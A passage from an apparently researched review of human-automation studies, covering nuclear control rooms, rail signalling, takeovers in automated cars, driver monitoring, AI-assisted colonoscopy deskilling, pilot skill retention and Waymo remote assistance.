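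Operators rated procedures as more difficult to carry out as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list this as support for the trade-off, with automation accounting for about 20 per cent of the variation in the ratings. They later warned that the ratings might reflect unfamiliar equipment or a dislike of automation. That is possible, but they also counted the operators' workload ratings as evidence against the trade-off. The difficulty ratings cannot show that performance got worse, but they are a reason to doubt that the automation had no drawbacks.

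Other critics pointed out that crews met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so it was unlikely to surprise them after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that crews still differed widely in whether and when they found the solution. This shows that the task remained hard, but crews could still have come to expect the failure. In the Berlin life-support experiments, a single early failure made people check an aid more carefully, so the repeated failures in these scenarios could have hidden some of the harm from automation.

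The two sides also disagree about what the hypothesis means. If it means that more automation always makes failures harder to handle, a few sound studies without the effect are enough to refute it. Its defenders treat it as a tendency that depends on conditions such as competing tasks and display quality, and one control-room experiment cannot refute that. But a designer cannot predict much from it without knowing how strongly those conditions apply in a particular control room.

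Jamieson and Skraaning describe two other experiments that add a little evidence. In one, more automated procedures sped up routine work without worsening performance after a failure. But most of the participants were engineers without operating licences, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the automated procedures. In the other, automation brought a reactor from a cold start to half power, with operators helping when something failed. Researchers searched the records for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases, but closer study did not reveal the performance losses they had expected. All the crews had highly automated equipment, so the experiment cannot show whether less automation would have been better.

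Taken together, these experiments give no good reason to assume that the laboratory trade-off applies to nuclear crews, and no proof that it doesn't.

### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the stuck valve led to a wider debate about what an automation failure is. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson rejected two definitions. One counts only failures of the automated aid itself, and so leaves out accidents in which automation worked as designed but received false data. The other counts any human misconception about automation, which is too broad to guide an experiment. They proposed sorting failures by how they arise. The examples here are simplified:

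| Kind of problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation breaks or contains an error | A controller stops working |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation works as designed but has bad data or meets conditions it was not built for | MCAS pushes an aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor |
| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design stops people from understanding or directing the automation | An autopilot changes mode without a clear signal |
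| Human or organisational slip | People misuse or misunderstand the automation | A pilot switches it off by accident |

Skraaning and Jamieson excluded slips from the problems that automation causes. Cooke disagreed in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, because a misleading name, poor design or inadequate training can cause slips. She wanted researchers to study how the whole system of people and machines responds to a failure, not just one operator with one machine.

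An experiment that Cooke describes shows why the kind of failure matters. Teams of three operated a simulated drone to take reconnaissance photographs, and one member of each team worked for the experimenters and played an intelligent machine. When a display stopped showing location information, the others worked around it by passing the information to each other. They had more trouble when the supposed machine misunderstood a request. Only repeating the request over and over worked, and many teams gave up and moved on to the next target. Some participants assumed they were at fault because they thought the machine ought to know better.

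Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, was more concerned about blame. After an accident, the term "automation failure" directs attention to the technology and "human performance challenge" to the operator, but neither encourages investigators to look at the organisation that tested the system or decided how to train people. Chiou suggested allowing several labels for one event, so that everyone responsible for part of the problem would have to help solve it. Mumaw thought human factors specialists should concentrate on whether the interface shows what automation is doing, since automation can contribute to an accident even when it performs as designed.

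Accident investigations need a broad definition so that they do not overlook the organisation, but experiments need a narrower one, because researchers can compare results only if they know what participants could see and do when the failure occurred. A single average for "performance after a failure" would hide the fact that a crew may notice at once that a controller has stopped, but has to question its own instruments to discover that automation is acting on false data.

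The debate produced broad agreement that experiments rely on too few kinds of failure. When researchers classified the failures in experiments on automated driving, they found only two studies that included a systemic failure. Skraaning and Jamieson were already taking part in experiments at Halden on how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures.

### Rail signallers and a closed platform

Disruption on a railway can put automation in conditions it was not built for. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson studied this with six signallers from a large London signal box, who control each train's route and when it may proceed. They had planned to recruit more, but the signal box was short of staff. All six had at least five years' experience there, and the simulator represented their own area and timetable.

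Each signaller worked for half an hour with each of three systems. In manual working, the signaller set every route. With auto-routes, trains followed fixed paths unless the signaller intervened. The most automated system, Automatic Route Setting, used the timetable to choose routes and settle conflicts between trains. After 15 minutes, an experimenter announced that a platform at a busy station had closed. Signallers had to send trains around it and could not rely on Automatic Route Setting to make the right decisions.

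Every two minutes, signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9. The simulator scored how closely the trains had kept to the timetable:

| System | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure | Timetable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |
| Auto-routes | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| Automatic Route Setting | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |

Workload rose most steeply with the most automated system but was still lower than with the others. It rose partly because signallers had to place electronic reminders on the closed section to stop the system from sending trains there. Both automated systems scored significantly better than manual working but did not differ significantly from each other. Balfe and colleagues concluded that a medium level of automation could provide much of the benefit, possibly at lower cost.

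Automation reduced the professionals' workload and improved their performance, which supports the favourable half of the trade-off. The experiment did not properly test the unfavourable half, because the simulator gave one score for the whole half hour, so a gain before the closure could hide a loss after it. The signallers also knew exactly when the disruption began and were trained to handle that kind of disruption.

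How the operators watched may be the more important evidence. With Automatic Route Setting, they sat back and watched the screens for about six minutes of every 15, compared with less than half a minute when working manually. They may still have been keeping track of the trains, but Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness because signalling had no validated test for it. An experimenter would need to stage an unannounced routing error to find out whether sitting back matters.

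### When showing more helps

Norman argued that the main problem with automation is that operators cannot see what it is doing. If he is right, showing them should help. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested this in three experiments with licensed nuclear crews, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. "Transparency" here means that operators can directly observe the automation's responsibilities, goals and effects.

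The first two experiments concerned automatic devices that work on individual parts of a plant. Some keep a pressure or temperature steady. Others block dangerous actions, keep readings within limits or switch groups of equipment on and off in a fixed order. Making the devices' activity visible improved the crews' performance. Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the same benefits in the third experiment, where automation took over whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing.

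This may be because the behaviour of a local device is easier to show than that of automation carrying out a procedure. An operator who sees that a controller has opened a valve unusually far has learned something specific about that part of the plant. To follow an automated procedure, the operator also has to know which step the automation has reached, why it chose that step and what it will do next. A display that shows all of this can require a lot of reading at a busy time.

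These experiments don't separate the effect of the type of automation from the effect of its display, because the third experiment changed both. A better display might have helped with procedures too. The results support showing operators what hidden controllers are doing, which was missing in Norman's case of the leaking fuel tank. They give less support to the idea that operators can safely supervise a machine that manages a whole task as long as it displays its activity.

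### Can novices stand in for operators?

Because licensed crews are hard to recruit, the NRC has tested whether novices can replace them in some experiments. It simplified the simulator by removing 43 per cent of the controls from the panels. It also gave each crew a leader from the research team so that crews would work through a scenario in much the same way. Novices checked readings, watched for changes and operated controls. Watkins and colleagues report that novices could do these tasks and that their workload was similar to that of formerly licensed operators, with some differences in detail.

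This supports using novices to compare, say, two ways of presenting a reading, but it doesn't show that they can stand in for operators when a fault is unfamiliar. The tasks required skills and rules that people can learn fairly quickly, whereas diagnosing a new fault takes knowledge of the plant built up over years. Two people can also find a task equally demanding but perform it very differently.

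Watkins and colleagues also compared automation that waits for consent with automation that acts unless the operator objects. The second kind did not reliably reduce workload and sometimes increased it, especially by making people feel short of time. This was most noticeable in the simpler tasks. The second kind sped up responses in some tasks but not in others. People who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and more variable performance. These results are another reason to doubt that a control room's degree of automation alone predicts how well people will work in it.

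### How regulators validate a control room

Regulators have to make decisions before researchers settle these questions. The NRC acknowledges that much of its human factors guidance comes from other fields, such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount from nuclear experiments. Reviewers use its main review guide, NUREG-0711, to assess whether a control room will keep operators vigilant and give them neither too much nor too little to do. They look at the alarms, displays and controls that each task needs, and at each crew member's workload.

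The final test, integrated system validation, uses a full-scope simulator. In outline it works like this:

1. The company applying for approval chooses scenarios that cover normal running, accidents and failures of equipment, including displays and automation.
2. Operators who did not help to design the control room run the scenarios on a simulator that closely matches it.
3. Observers compare the crews' performance with limits set in advance, such as the time allowed to start emergency cooling. They also record workload and awareness to help explain any problems.
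4. The company investigates each shortfall, changes the design, procedures or training, and repeats tests where necessary.

NRC staff review the methods and results. Watkins and colleagues note that companies may measure workload only with a standard questionnaire that operators complete after a task. In the NRC's own experiments, measurements of brain and heart activity showed some effects of automation that questionnaires did not. Watkins and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider such measurements for complex digital systems, along with performance on a secondary task.

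Validation is good at finding design faults, but less good at showing that crews rarely fail. If three out of six crews overlook the same alarm, the company has learned something important despite the small sample. But if all six crews handle a scenario correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. To show that crews fail less than once in 100 attempts, a company would need about 300 independent runs without a failure. No company could find that many crews for every scenario, so regulators rely on human reliability analysis to estimate small error probabilities.

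A planned scenario cannot include a failure that nobody foresaw, but the company can come closer to one by having people outside the design team choose the faults and by including some faults that no procedure covers.

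## Experiments on handing control back to drivers

Control-room experiments often have only six or eight crews. Driving researchers can recruit ordinary motorists, and by the end of 2018 they had run well over a hundred experiments on how people take back control of a car. Drivers usually get no special training for this, and on a motorway they may have only seconds to respond, while a control-room crew has minutes.

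### Partial and conditional automation

The engineering body SAE International ranks driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full), and most of the research concerns levels 2 and 3. At level 2 (partial automation), the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in without being asked. At level 3 (conditional automation), the car also monitors the road. The driver may read or watch a film, but has to take over when the car makes a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on the dashboard.

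Drivers have to monitor a partially automated car, but with conditional automation they only need to be ready to take over. The car must therefore detect trouble early enough for a driver who has been reading to put the book down, look up and steer.

### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They measured take-over time from the request to take over, or from the appearance of a hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times, one for each group or condition, had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no need to hurry.

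Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly. These are the average differences:

| Comparison | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
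| A request with sound instead of only a visual one* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer experiments.

Drivers who have longer to take over use some of the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so the first row does not mean that extra time makes takeovers harder. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues advise designers not to treat a short takeover time as a goal in itself. Age made no consistent difference, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70.

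Practice is a reason to distrust the overall average takeover time. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not the participant's first. A car owner whose first takeover request comes after months of uneventful driving may well be slower.

### From seconds to metres

At 120 km/h a car covers about 33 metres a second, so it travels 91 metres in 2.72 seconds. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 79 metres:

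33.3² / (2 × 7) = 79.

The average driver therefore needs 170 metres to stop. Researchers most often give drivers 7 seconds' warning, which puts the obstacle 233 metres away when the request sounds and leaves 63 metres to spare.

Slower drivers may not stop in time even when the average driver would. To stop in time, a driver has to start braking within 4.6 seconds. Suppose that takeover times average 2.72 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 5 in 100 drivers will brake too late if the standard deviation between drivers is 1 second, and about 13 in 100 will if it is 2 seconds.

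Both standard deviations are invented. The 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report measures how much averages varied between experiments, not how much drivers varied. Some drivers who react late could also avoid a crash by swerving.

Zhang and colleagues found that groups that took longer on average to take back control also varied more, so the average gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers are. But experimenters sometimes left out people who never responded, and a driver who has fallen asleep may be slower than anyone in a typical experiment. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to say how much warning is safe.

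One member of that team later criticised this whole line of research, including his own part in it. In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) argue that a car that can reliably recognise an obstacle from 233 metres should also be able to brake for it. They see no clear reason to hand a potentially lethal situation to a person instead. This argument is convincing for obstacles but matters less for roadworks or a motorway exit, which the car can know about from a map. In those cases, however, the car can give 20 seconds' notice or more, so its designers learn little from experiments that give drivers 5 or 7 seconds.

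### Regaining the wheel and regaining understanding

A driver can take the wheel quickly and still not know what is happening. In an earlier simulator experiment, drivers took over within a couple of seconds whether they had 5 or 7 seconds' warning, but those with 5 seconds braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots.

Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, measured how long drivers take to return to normal driving after taking back control. Twenty people answered trivia questions on a tablet while a large moving simulator drove them along a highway. After each takeover, the researchers tracked speed, steering corrections, lane position and gaze in five-second steps. Drivers needed 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 500 to 830 metres. Takeover requests for unexpected events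 came only 5 or 10 seconds ahead, so drivers had to deal with the event before their driving had returned to normal.

Drivers are slow to return their gaze to the road ahead on real roads too. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports an experiment in which a hidden driver in the back seat simulated the automation. For up to 15 seconds after a request to take over, people looked at the road ahead less than when driving manually. They looked at the instrument panel, among other places, so the request may have drawn their eyes away.

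Taking over from automation impaired driving less on a test track than in earlier simulator studies. In *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 people played a game on a tablet during 4.5 or 14 minutes of automated driving, then took over and steered through a simulated road-work zone at about 60 to 70 km/h. Nobody crashed, and speed and acceleration were only slightly higher than in manual driving. The use of a real car may explain the milder effect, but so may the early takeover request, which came 5 to 7 seconds before the cones were visible. Practice may also have helped, since the drivers had already been through the cones twice.

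Steady steering and eyes on the road are only indirect signs that a driver understands the traffic situation, because a driver can stay in lane without having noticed a motorcycle behind.

### What drivers do under partial automation

Partial automation works as a fail-safe only if drivers keep watching. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared it with manual driving. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, so that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In this table, a positive number means more under partial automation:

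| Measure | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, all measures | −0.04 | No |
| Workload as drivers rate it | −0.23 | No |
| Workload from reaction tests | +0.13 | Yes |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | +0.51 | Yes |
| Other activities, such as using a phone | +0.28 | Yes |
| Other activities, simulators only | +0.76 | Yes |
| Other activities, real roads only | +0.11 | No |

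The change in gaze is the best-supported result. It remained when Vasta and Biondi excluded glances at the instrument panel, some of which could be part of supervising the automation. They also found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

The evidence on other activities is weaker. Three simulator samples produced most of the overall effect, and there were signs of publication bias. Drivers on real roads may have behaved better because an experimenter was usually in the car. Records of everyday use can partly avoid this problem.

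The workload results conflict. Drivers tended to rate partial automation as easier, but they reacted slightly more slowly to test signals while using it. Slow reactions are usually interpreted as a sign of high workload, but Vasta and Biondi point out that having too little to do can also cause them. Overall, their results do not support the idea that supervising a car reliably frees mental capacity for spotting hazards.

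### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Drivers can also fail to intervene when their eyes are on the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 people spent 30 minutes supervising a car that steered and braked almost perfectly as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then changed lanes to reveal either a rubbish bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the object while looking at it.

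They had all received instructions about the system's limits, and most had attended classroom training that gave objects in the lane as an example. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 drives in more detail. The object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead vehicle, and reappeared when it was about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, away.

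| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 |
| Met the balloon car | 30 | 8 |
| Met the rubbish bag | 46 | 13 |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 |
| Medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

People hit the balloon car about as often as the bag, though a driver might reasonably decide to run over a bag. Of the 21 who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel and about half never steered. Nearly all said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They had the information but did not see that they needed to act on it, like the Berlin students who opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

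The study had 76 drivers, so the true crash rate could be from about 19 to 39 per cent. The drivers also knew they were in a study, with a safety driver and a test leader in the back seat, and some may have assumed that nobody would let them crash. They rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers. The link between trust and crashing is therefore less certain than it looks in the table.

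### Earlier and staged requests

In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) tested earlier warnings in the same obstacle scenario. Thirty-three people rode in a car that appeared to drive itself and were free to read or use a phone. The car issued a takeover request either 18 or 9 seconds before it would reach the balloon car. Another 15 people drove with adaptive cruise control, which controlled the speed while they steered. Nobody crashed. Drivers given the 18-second request braked earliest, some before they could see that the lane was blocked.

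None of the 33 people who had been free to ignore the road hit the balloon car, compared with eight of the 30 who had been supervising. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although it comes from separate experiments. Pipkorn and colleagues think the request to take control helped partly because it made responsibility clear. Drivers pressed two buttons to take control, and a voice told them to drive the car.

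An 18-second warning is harder to provide outside a test track. The balloon car became visible only about 11 seconds before the test car would reach it, so a car on a public road would need information from another vehicle or some other outside source to warn its driver that early.

Staged requests begin gently and become more urgent. Schwarz and colleagues describe a test-track study in which the car first told drivers to prepare for manual control, then asked them to switch off the automation, and finally repeated the request with orange and red alerts. Drivers took 17 seconds on average to respond, compared with 2.1 to 2.3 seconds for a single urgent alert. A countdown probably encouraged them to wait. At 120 km/h a car travels 567 metres in 17 seconds, so this approach suits a planned handover before an exit much better than a sudden obstacle. The response times don't show whether staged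 requests lead to better driving afterwards.

### Driver monitoring and shared steering

Victor and colleagues also tested a form of driver monitoring, in which a test leader watched each driver on video and triggered a reminder after long or repeated glances away. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where the rules required it, their hands on the wheel, but they did not prevent the crashes. The 21 drivers who crashed were looking at the road in the final seconds, so a camera that checked only their gaze then would not have flagged them.

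A longer record of gaze was more informative. A later analysis of these drives, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues in their 2021 paper, found that 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the previous half hour. Slow responses to reminders and an unusually fixed gaze were also warning signs. A monitoring system might use these patterns to give the driver a less demanding role before anything goes wrong, but researchers would have to test whether the patterns predict crashes in a new group of drivers.

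Monitoring may work better for some failures than others. In another experiment cited in the same paper, drivers who ignored reminders had to put their hands on the wheel. With this rule, drivers coped better when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers can feel a drift through the wheel, but the wheel gives them no information about a stationary car ahead.

Requiring contact with the wheel is also a much weaker requirement than shared steering, in which driver and car steer together. The Volvo drivers only had to touch the wheel, and those who did steered no earlier than the others. Victor and colleagues concluded that a car should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver must lead and share control. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that less precise lane-keeping might make drivers steer more and trust the car less. Neither experiment tested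 this, so the evidence here supports early requests more strongly than shared steering.

### When the car does not ask

A car that requests a takeover has already detected its own limit. De Winter and colleagues calculate that 93 per cent of the takeover times in the 2019 meta-analysis were measured after a request, whereas safety drivers in test cars on public roads usually step in before the automation has detected a problem. Even trained safety drivers can miss a hazard, as one did when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Schwarz and colleagues deliberately left out cases where the car fails to request a takeover, and called this failure particularly concerning.

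Participants also tend to expect a takeover, because they have usually come to test an automated car, experimenters often tell them to be ready, and sessions often include several takeovers. The average session lasts about 51 minutes, so few people have time to become as drowsy or as trusting as they might after a year of commuting.

Some researchers have begun to build experiments around silent failures. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) bases its real-vehicle test scenarios on crashes in which partial automation gave no warning.

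In one of these crashes, on a clear December night in 2022, a car on a lit urban expressway approached roadworks marked with cones and signs. It braked and steered only at the last moment and hit an engineering vehicle. The driver had relied too much on the automation, and nothing had prompted them to take over.

An experiment discussed by Pipkorn and colleagues (2021) shows that drivers react later when they expect the car to brake for them. When the vehicle ahead braked and adaptive cruise control failed to respond and gave no warning, its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who knew they had to brake themselves.

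The Volvo obstacle experiments come closest to testing a driver as a fail-safe, because the car gave no takeover request. But the researchers knew the car would not respond to objects in the lane, and had told the drivers to expect to intervene. Drivers who meet an unforeseen failure have neither a request nor a briefing.

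## Records of everyday use: attention, skill and remote help

Driving experiments usually last less than an hour, with somebody watching. Records of everyday use can cover months of real driving or patient care. They can also capture rare events that few experimenters would think to stage, such as a power cut that strands driverless cars across a city. But researchers can't control the conditions, which makes causes harder to identify. Drivers choose when to switch automation on, and a clinic may get new software and a different mix of patients in the same month, so a change in behaviour may have little to do with the automation.

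### A month with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to film people driving borrowed cars for four weeks. The first ten used a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that the likelihood of these drivers being disengaged had more than doubled by the end of the four weeks. Signs of disengagement included handling a phone and taking both hands off the wheel.

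Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalysed this group and added two more. They measured how much of their time on motorways and similar roads drivers spent on activities that need the eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone:

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
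| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were careful with Pilot Assist at first, but the share of time they spent on other activities more than tripled in the second fortnight. Group C spent about a third of its time on other activities from the beginning. Three differences could explain this, and the study cannot separate their effects: Volvo had updated the software between groups, group C drove more than twice as many hours as either of the others, and its training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about its limits.

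The tripling is based on very little driving. In the second fortnight, group A used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour and group B for 36 minutes, so group B's 24.7 per cent amounts to about nine minutes. Only group B's increase was statistically significant, with the odds of doing something else rising by a factor of 4.4 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 15.8). Drivers may also have switched Pilot Assist on when the road was easy, which is when they would have been most tempted to eat or pick up a phone anyway.

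Vasta and Biondi found little increase in non-driving activities on real roads, possibly because an experimenter was usually in the car. Reagan and colleagues recorded drivers with cameras and no experimenter present, and two of the three groups did significantly more of these activities with Pilot Assist than without it in one of the two fortnights. This suggests that an experimenter's presence restrains people, though the samples are small.

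### Learning how long the car will wait

Many cars remind inattentive drivers to take hold of the wheel. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how 14 people responded to these reminders during their first month with Tesla's Autopilot. In the 2020 cars they drove, a silent message appeared on the screen if a sensor detected too little turning force on the steering wheel. Drivers who did not respond usually heard a tone within about 15 seconds. If they still did nothing, the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

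The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, silent reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that escalated further fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Lockouts fell from nine to one, although one driver accounted for 12 of the month's 16.

Drivers learned to respond before the car did anything they disliked, but they also spent more time looking away and doing other things. Around the silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first.

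Mueller and colleagues conclude that well-designed safeguards can make drivers behave more safely, because people learn the rules a car enforces. But those rules have to require the behaviour that matters for safety. In about half of the silent reminders where the video was clear enough to tell, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it. Drivers also cancelled 126 reminders with a knee or another part of the body. A system that required them to look at the road would be harder to satisfy in this way, though some drivers in the Volvo test-track experiments were looking straight at the obstacle they hit.

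The two studies measured signs of readiness, such as where drivers looked and what they did with their hands. They did not count crashes or successful interventions, so they do not show how many failures these drivers would have caught.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Skill is harder to film than attention, but routine medical records sometimes capture it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

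In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

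A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the clinics' workload had nearly doubled, from 795 examinations to 1,382, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking for growths.

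The decline also varied between doctors and clinics. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest declines. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

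In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent without AI in the earlier period, although this difference was not significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI has already made worse. But if AI helps at all, the lower rate could equally mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

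Osmani also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. They say this becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong, so they recommend regular practice with it switched off and separate checks on performance with and without it. In a reply published with the letter, members of the Polish team described their study as a way of generating hypotheses.

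### Studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial removed the AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after its use. They recorded how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
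|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors were affected because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may fade once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.

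The explanation based on timing fits a study from Japan less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Its doctors therefore kept working both with and without AI, much like those in Poland, yet their unaided detection rate did not decline over three years. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve for other reasons over that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

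The Polish result is a reason to monitor how well doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence that AI reduces their skill. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI for several months, and others to use it on alternate days, would separate the effect of AI from the effects of changes in patients and workload.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had spent their airline careers flying largely with automation and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic flight aids off, and none practised navigating with the older radio beacons.

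The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During arrivals without the autopilot or its guidance display, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with 4 and 1 when the autopilot flew. These differences were not significant.

Navigating without the flight computer went much worse, although nearly all the pilots could still operate the radio equipment. Six of the 16 flew the wrong heading after abandoning an approach, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Most of the mistakes came from failing to check the chart and work out what had to happen next.

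The researchers then gave the pilots faulty instruments and secretly disabled the warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not respond well:

| Fault | Identified the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Compass heading wrong | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

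Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Those who said their airlines' refresher training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar faults.

Bainbridge expected both manual and diagnostic skills to fade, but in this study the pilots' thinking seems to have suffered more than their handling. This is a problem for a human-centred fail-safe, because people have to understand an unforeseen failure before their handling skills are much use. The study did not test the same pilots earlier, so it cannot show how much their skills had declined. But Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment with a similar pattern, in which pilots who had stopped flying for four months kept their control skills but forgot much of the procedure.

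About every two minutes, the researchers also asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think pilots may preserve these skills by paying attention to what the automation does. It may also be that weaker pilots daydream more, and 16 people are too few to be sure.

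### How a driverless car gets help

Waymo uses remote assistance for its driverless taxis. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to an agent in an operations centre. TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage* says the agent sees live and recorded camera images and a three-dimensional map of what the sensors detect. The agent answers, and the car's software continues driving. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes over a data link. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) notes that robotaxi companies differ in how much remote control they use.

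A car that requests confirmation from a remote agent waits for the answer before proceeding. The agent can study the scene while the car stands still, which avoids the few-second takeovers that make a driver a poor standby. This works only if the car can safely stand still and an agent is free.

### The San Francisco power cut

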